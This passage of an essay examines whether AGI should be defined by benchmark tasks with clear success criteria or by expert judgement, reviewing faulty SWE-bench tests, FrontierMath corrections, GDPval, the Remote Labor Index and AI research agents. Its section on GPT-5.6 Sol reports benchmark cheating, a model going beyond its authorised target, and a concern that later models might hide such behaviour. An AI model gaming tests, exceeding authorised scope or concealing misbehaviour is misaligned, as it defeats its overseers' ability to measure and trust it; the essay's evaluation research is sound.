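The study is strong evidence that automatic scoring overstates success, because it compares different verdicts on the same work. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because the issues in the benchmark were small repairs with an agreed goal, and nobody had to decide what was worth building. The human-written changes averaged about 17 lines.

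### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI has done much more than make small repairs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. TNW counted 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and reported OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important step towards the full Riemann hypothesis.

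Levent Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge directing the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposing and developing arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows what an internal version of Claude could do, not what the models available to Anthropic's customers could do.

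The proof has been checked about as thoroughly as a computer can check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their own checks, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors. Mint explains that two of the proof checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no human yet fully understood the proof.

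On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it after computers had verified the 17 million lines of Lean.

There is a good argument that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be evidence of open-ended ability as well. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Finding the proof would require deciding which ideas are promising and when to abandon one, and those decisions have no clear success criteria, even though the finished proof can be checked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes a similar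 inference among AI researchers, who reason that a system capable of proving the hypothesis could probably also substantially improve the design and training of AI models.

However, Alpöge made some of the decisions about direction himself, and it is hard to know how much they contributed. Mathematics also gives much faster feedback than management, because a proof checker can test each formal step immediately. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

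Part of a mathematician's work is also open-ended. A proof checker establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want ideas they can understand and use elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford told reporters he was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and other mathematicians will have to judge how good they are.

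### Research papers that experts have to judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do research that no program can grade. They found two teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each team gave an agent the central question of its paper without suggesting how to answer it, and later graded the agent's paper as it would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the teams hadn't published them.

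One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for processors to run its experiments.

The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"). They thought the experiments were poorly motivated, the writing was hard to follow and the conclusions were unsupported, but they found a few minor results interesting and were impressed by the literature reviews.

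The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults on rented processors and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did.

Most of the agents' mistakes were in choosing what to do next. Both began with ideas similar to the authors' own early ones, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data and, when they failed, argued that no method of that type would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this a "proof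 by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, despite recognizing that their papers weren't good enough.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with open-endedness. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both agents ignored rules about how long to explore. A program could check either requirement. The agents acknowledged the rules early on but later stopped following them, so the length of the task may explain part of the poor performance. A six-day task with a clear criterion would be a useful comparison, because an agent that lost track of its instructions might fail that too.

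Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-change experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, in case their set-up had held Claude back. The GPT agent found a better, real-world set of data, but it spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes as Claude.

Two papers can't represent all research, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. The graders had also answered the question themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team already thought runaway self-improvement by AI was unlikely to come soon, which they say could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the experiment. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research. The team has published the reviews so others can check its interpretation.

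The level of human performance that a definition of AGI requires also matters. Most adults, and many scientists, couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. If a system fails to do so, that is evidence that it doesn't match leading researchers, but it doesn't show that the system would do worse than an average office worker at ordinary open-ended work.

The contrast between the proof and the papers is suggestive, but the comparison is not controlled. A later, internal model produced the Riemann proof with an expert mathematician, whereas Opus 4.8 produced the two papers almost alone. The agents might have produced a publishable paper if an expert had steered them away from their weak experiments.

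AI seems to speed up research when people direct it. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic's researchers told METR they used AI mainly as an assistant, with fully autonomous contributions still playing a smaller part.

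METR also warned that the index behind its estimate may overstate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Even with access to the company's internal data, METR couldn't say whether progress on tasks with clear criteria meant equal progress on other tasks.

### Office projects and newer models

More recent models also show weaknesses in realistic office work. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, simulates projects lasting several weeks. Models have to work through thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in the rubric on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

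The 3% success rate is less bad than it seems, because a project can fail on one detail. If a rubric had 20 independent requirements and a model met each of them 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of projects. Whether such work is nearly good enough or useless depends on which requirements the model misses, since one missed detail could defeat the purpose of a safety report.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis and Google DeepMind released MKA, a test with 200 tasks based on the work of specialists in 83 occupations. Each task would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one, the model receives the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and has to find doors and windows that don't match between drawings, then present the errors with evidence. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Claude Fable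 5.2 did best, meeting a weighted average of 56.6% of the most difficult requirements. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53%, too close to say which was better.

Claude Fable 5.2, which is from the same company and the same month as the Riemann proof, scored 56.6%, so success on some very hard tasks with clear criteria doesn't guarantee success on a morning's work for an architect. The results can't show that the lack of clear criteria caused the difference, because whether a door is mismatched has a right answer, and some models may have failed because they misread a drawing rather than because they lacked judgement.

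OpenAI's figures on everyday tasks are more encouraging. About 100 users described things they wanted AI to do, from shopping to finding a flat, and wrote the grading rubrics themselves. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 80%, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The benchmark is OpenAI's own, and users had to show that they understood what a right answer looked like, which probably excluded the vaguest requests. Still, an increase of about 30 points in nine months suggests that models also improve on work that a program can't mark.

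### AI judges and feedback

Developers may be able to train models on open-ended work by using an AI judge instead of a program to score each attempt. A market strategy that met seven of the ten points in a rubric could earn a reward of 0.7, and the rest of the training loop would stay the same. METR suggested in its August 2025 study that the gap between automatic scores and human reviews is less likely to be a lasting barrier if AI judges can provide useful rewards for such work.

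Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the hand-picked data and overconfident conclusions. The models seemed better at recognising weak research than at doing strong research, and training could exploit that difference by rewarding drafts that satisfied the reviewer.

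Both papers given to the AI reviewer deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The researchers would have to give it good papers too to find out whether it could recognise quality. It was also more lenient than the experts, usually returning "Weak Reject", and it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A model trained to satisfy that tool would learn to write papers that the human experts would reject.

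Even if training with AI judges works, it could make scores on tasks with clear criteria a worse guide to performance on open-ended work. Suppose two companies train their models equally well on mathematics and code, but only one also trains its model with good judges of business writing. The two models would score the same on clear tasks, but the market strategies they write could differ greatly in quality. A definition of AGI that includes open-ended work might therefore become easier to meet without the narrower definition becoming a better substitute for it.

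Feedback could also close much of the gap. Many of the faults that METR's two studies found in models' work, such as missing documentation, are ones a reviewer could point out in a sentence and a model could fix in minutes. Almost every employee gets to revise their work after feedback, so a comparison that doesn't let models do the same seems unfair.

The agents in the research experiment got many rounds of feedback from AI reviewers, but it helped less than one might hope. They responded to basic criticisms by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded one after another. An agent can act directly on a comment like "add the missing documentation", but it needs a new idea to address "this experiment doesn't answer the question". Kirgis and colleagues didn't test whether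 the agents would have made better use of advice from the human experts during the project.

### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies compares the two kinds of work under the same conditions. A decisive study would draw clear-criteria and open-ended tasks from the same dated list of paid work, matched by how long they take people. Skilled people and models from several companies would do both kinds, with the same tools and the same number of rounds of feedback. Experts would judge the open-ended work without knowing who or what produced it, and their ratings of the human work would show how strict they were, as in METR's second study.

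The researchers would use some of the models to work out how clear-criteria scores relate to the experts' verdicts, then try to predict the verdicts on the other models. Suppose three of these each pass 95% of the clear-criteria tasks. The table shows two possible results for their open-ended work, as a percentage of the human acceptance rate.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success carries over | 89% | 91% | 93% |
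| Success doesn't reliably carry over | 35% | 60% | 90% |

In the first case, the narrower definition would be a good stand-in, and testers could skip most of the judging. In the second, models with the same clear-criteria score would differ widely in open-ended ability. If 70% of tasks are open-ended, as the coverage argument assumes, a model would need to score about 88% on them to meet a threshold of "nearly all". All three models would qualify in the first case if the human acceptance rate counts as full marks, but only Model C would in the second.

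If the three models instead scored 58%, 60% and 62%, clear-criteria scores would overstate open-ended ability, but consistently. Testers could keep using the cheap clear-criteria test and correct for the difference. They would need to repeat the full comparison whenever developers changed their training methods, because a correction based on models trained mostly on tasks marked by programs might be wrong for models trained with AI judges.

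## How far clear success criteria can be trusted

The main attraction of counting only tasks with clear success criteria is that nobody should be able to dispute the verdicts. In 2026, however, the organisations behind several well-known tests found that many of the tests' verdicts were wrong or uncertain. A scoring program applies its rule the same way every time, but that doesn't help if the rule is wrong, if a model finds a way around it, or if the model saw the answers in training.

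### Tests that fail correct code

Suppose a task asks for a function that calculates the average of a list of numbers. If the test calls a function named "mean", a correct function named "average" fails, even though the instructions didn't specify a name. If the only list in the test is 2 and 4, a function that returns the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers passes, because the midpoint and the average are both 3. The same function is wrong for the list 1, 1, 4, where it returns 2.5 but the average is 2.

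SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark whose tests METR compared with maintainers' decisions, and OpenAI found that many of those tests failed correct work. The original developers wrote most of the tests to check their own fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

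In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that the instructions didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, developers had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests covered all three, but the instructions described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

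The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A system that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been partly due to the limits of the test.

Because the problems chosen were ones that a model had failed, the engineers were also unlikely to find tests that pass faulty code. METR's maintainers had found plenty of faulty code that passed.

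OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

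The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks, because solving every sound task would earn only 70%. Some of those passes may have been deserved, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but the score doesn't show how many.

The two reviews differed by 49 tasks because deciding whether a test is broken takes judgement. A good programmer can infer some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but engineers disagree about which ones. The program's result is clear only after people have decided which requirements a programmer should be expected to infer.

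### Rankings and thresholds

A short formula shows how these errors affect a score:

$$s = p(1 - a) + (1 - p)b$$

- s is the score.
- p is the share of tasks the system really does correctly.
- a is the share of correct solutions that the test fails.
- b is the share of wrong solutions that the test passes.

Suppose a system does 80% of the tasks correctly, and the test fails 20% of correct solutions and passes 10% of wrong ones. The system scores 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 66%. If the threshold for AGI is 70%, the system falls short even though its true success rate is ten points above the threshold.

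If a and b are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, better systems still get higher scores. A faulty test can therefore rank systems correctly but give the wrong result on whether any of them has reached the threshold a definition of AGI sets.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, created the benchmark and in June 2026 corrected or removed 42% of its problems. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's own posts.

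### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath had seemed unlikely to need such a large correction. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced it as a set of original, unpublished problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. They chose mathematics partly because a program can check the answers rigorously. Reviewers made sure a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right. In a second review of a random sample, mathematicians found errors in about one in 20 problems.

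The later audit found more than eight times as many. It began after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Two AI models flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of 350.

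Two smaller repairs in January 2026 show how such errors produce wrong verdicts. In one case, recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI fixed a faulty grading program, re-graded old solutions, and found that five versions of OpenAI's models had the right answer. In the other, Epoch AI corrected a misstated problem and ran the leading models on it again.

A program with a correct answer key can still give credit for incomplete work, because it checks only the final answer. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, models had together solved only three of its problems. 量子位 notes that those solutions relied on assumptions that were true but that the models hadn't properly justified. A mathematician refereeing a paper would have sent them back. Whether they should count here depends on whether the test is meant to measure finding answers or proving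 them.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an error-free rule can be exploited. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with those attempts counted as successes and with them discarded.

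| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a definition of AGI required a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, the same behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol would fall far short under METR's usual rule and pass under either of the other two.

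Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as successes makes no sense in a test of ability, because a model that gets a high score without doing the task hasn't shown that it can do it. Counting them all as failures may make the horizon too short, because a model that cheats may still be able to do the task. Discarding them could overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, and it left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks.

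Each long task has a large effect on METR's estimates because there are so few of them. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This is reasonable, but METR reached the conclusion by expert judgement, which the clear criteria were supposed to make unnecessary.

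Deciding what counts as cheating also takes judgement. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Whether a strategy is disallowed depends on how carefully someone wrote the instructions, and METR believes that the wording can also affect how often models cheat. Testers differ in what they allow. Searching the web would be cheating in a university exam, but *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch AI let models do it while solving FrontierMath problems because the problems weren't public and mathematicians look things up too.

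A correct answer earns the same point even if it was found by a legitimate method that the test's author didn't have in mind, such as a numerical shortcut. Jay Pantone wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI had failed to solve. According to 量子位, he said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

Testers can only penalise cheating they detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test the company built itself, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved. But METR had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

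### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination means that a model has learned a test's problems or answers during training, whether or not anyone intended to cheat. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and AI developers collect training data from the same projects. A model that has seen a fix may do better even if it can't repeat the fix word for word.

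To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave exact details of one problem and its fix from the identification number alone.

Contamination makes faulty tests more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software. Contamination lowers a, the share of correct solutions that the tests fail, but only for models trained on the answers. Suppose a second system also does 80% of the tasks correctly but was trained on many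 of the fixes, so the tests fail only 5% of its correct solutions. It scores 78% and the first system 66%, although they are equally good, so the ranking is unreliable too.

Keeping test problems secret reduces the risk of a leak. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither gap was statistically significant, so these results are mild evidence against a leak.

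Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. If a program can check whether a model meets a published criterion, developers can use that check as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the world agreed that AGI must explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a company that wanted the label could build thousands of games full of rooms, keys and ladders, and train its model on them. The model might then pass without getting better at anything else. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that a company can do this by accident, if someone there buys training tasks that resemble a hidden test.

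### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, spent weeks turning research in their own fields into problems with answers a program could check. Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By September 2026 AI had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart.

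The January 2026 record of 31% in the table comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The last three scores use the corrected problem set, so the corrections may explain part of the jump after GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Set of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
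| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The host of the Epoch AI podcast estimates that most benchmarks now last for months and very good ones for a year or two, so fourteen months is not unusually short. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, in less than six months.

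Burnham doesn't see saturation as a problem, because a saturated benchmark still shows that models can do tasks like the ones in it. That is true, and it is enough for a benchmark, but meeting a definition of AGI has to show broader ability. If someone had defined mathematical AGI in July 2025 as scoring 95% on Tier 4, the definition would have sounded demanding, and Astra would have met it by September 2026. People would then have had to accept that Astra was a mathematical AGI or change the definition.

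They would have had some reason to change it. The same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and nobody was known to have solved. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem. That score doesn't put Astra below human level, since people hadn't solved the problems. The test can also reject good mathematics, because it accepts only proofs written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could find an 18-page proof, use up its budget translating it into Lean, and get no credit for it.

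It is becoming hard to design a clear-criteria test that still compares AI with people. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old approach as using text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts a few hours, and can still be done better by experts than by AI. It calls that approach obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of these features. Tests built on unsolved problems are still easy to grade, but they can't show whether a system matches people. Tests that use images or much longer tasks keep both the easy grading and the human comparison, though probably not for long.

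A definition could instead require success on the current version of a test that gets new problems every year. Someone would then have to decide whether this year's problems were as hard as last year's and tested the same ability. Otherwise, a system could qualify one year and fail the next without having changed.

### Finding and repairing the faults

Defenders of clear criteria can reply that we know about all these faults because the rules were explicit enough to check. Anyone can compare the test that required "get_annotation" with the instructions and see that a correct solution would fail. Evaluators can also count the errors in an explicit rule and correct many verdicts with one repair, as Epoch AI did when it fixed its grading program and re-scored five model versions. OpenAI says faults have recently become easier to find because AI models can now inspect tests and failed attempts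 in much greater depth.

This is a good argument for using clear criteria to measure progress, but a weaker one for using them to define AGI, partly because the repairs came late. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and FrontierMath was corrected 19 months after its launch. If a contract or a law had depended on a score in the meantime, people would have acted on the wrong result.

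Letting people check a test also conflicts with keeping it out of training data. The SWE-bench problems were public, so outsiders could inspect them, but models had seen the answers. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, which limited contamination but left few people able to spot the errors. OpenAI was one of those few, but it had paid for the benchmark, which was used to test its own models. The FrontierMath corrections raised scores, and OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems its own model had struggled with. The faults it found were real, but companies have more reason to look for errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them. Independent testers face limits too. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

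One possible remedy is to count a score towards AGI only after outsiders have spent a year looking for faulty tests, cheating and contamination, much as the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years before it accepts a proof. Both of those audits took more than a year to arrive, so a year might be too short. But Astra's predecessors went from 13% to 90% on Tier 4 in less than a year.

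## How far expert judgement of open-ended work can be trusted

Including open-ended work in a definition of AGI means relying on judges, so whether a system qualifies might depend on which panel judges it. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, test AI on paid work and use human judges. Their results give a good idea of how often judges disagree and when their disagreement matters.

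### GDPval's blind comparisons

OpenAI wanted GDPval to reflect the US economy, so its researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of the tasks are done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

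Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices, and look up the standards it must meet.

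OpenAI's main results use 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Judges from the relevant occupation receive the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the work, which takes over an hour on average. Each model attempts each task three times, and three judges compare each attempt with the human expert's work, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

Removing the labels doesn't always hide who did the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A judge who dislikes AI writing could still mark it down.

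Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement between human judges. Two judges score 1 if they reach the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. Judges who chose at random between win, tie and loss would average 56% on this scale, so 71% is better than chance but well short of consensus. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings.

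When OpenAI launched the benchmark, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, again with experts judging. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If OpenAI kept to its standard method, professionals judged the work there too.

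Counting ties as successes inflates these scores. Suppose an AI and a professional are equally good, and judges call 20% of comparisons a tie. Each wins 40%, so the AI "wins or ties" 60% of the time, and a score of 60% means only parity. A fairer method counts a tie as half a win. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it scores 67% this way, still clearly above parity at 50%.

A score above parity on GDPval doesn't show that a model can do the jobs the tasks come from. The tasks leave out communication between people, proprietary software and knowledge that nobody has written down. Models also get full instructions and one attempt at each task, and reviewers rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

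Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much GDPval's full instructions help by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval tasks need judges, like other open-ended work, but their full instructions remove one of the main difficulties of that work, which is working out the context.

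A win rate also counts all losses equally, however serious they are. When experts rated the seriousness of GPT-5's failures, they most often called the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. An employer might hire someone whose work is usually a little worse than a colleague's, but not if that person occasionally recommends fraud.

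OpenAI has since made a follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. This gain doesn't show whether either model matches a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They hired 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere. The final 240 projects had taken people 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered.

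One brief asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring, redesigned with a differently cut stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Others ask for product animations, floor plans or music. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

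Evaluators are asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work, which is meant to stop them from applying their own tastes. They also have to excuse minor flaws in the AI's work that the professional's work shares. But they know which version is the professional's, and their training covers common AI mistakes, which could make them stricter with the AI.

Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts, compared with 71% in GDPval, but almost all the AI work they judged was bad. The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, they would still agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), because they would nearly always both say no. The 94.4% figure therefore shows that evaluators can recognise obvious failures, but gives very little evidence of whether they agree on good work.

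In a harder comparison, evaluators chose between two AI versions of the same project or called them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to matter. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each automation-rate verdict. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

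Those agreement figures date from launch. Scores have risen a great deal since, though people still judge all the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Import AI (2026), reporting the results in July, gave 16.1% for the best model.) By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%.

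The top two models in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* succeeded on 21.25% and 20.83% of its 240 projects, which is 51 and 50 projects. One evaluator changing their mind could therefore have produced a tie. *RLI* gives no confidence interval for the success rate, but the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Neither that margin nor a few changed votes could bring 21% near a threshold of "most".

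A person's score is harder to estimate. Each project has only one professional version, which counts as a success by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written code that their projects had already merged. If second freelancers matched the first on 70% of projects, an AI that scored 70% would be as good as a typical professional, even though it would be marked as failing the other 30%.

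### Why GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one benchmark and 6.3% on the other

GDPval results suggest that GPT-5.5 is better than most professionals, while Remote Labor Index results suggest that it can hardly do paid work at all. This gap gives little reason to distrust human judges, because most of it comes from differences in the tasks. The judges had similar questions to answer, since both benchmarks compare AI work with a professional's and count equal quality as a success.

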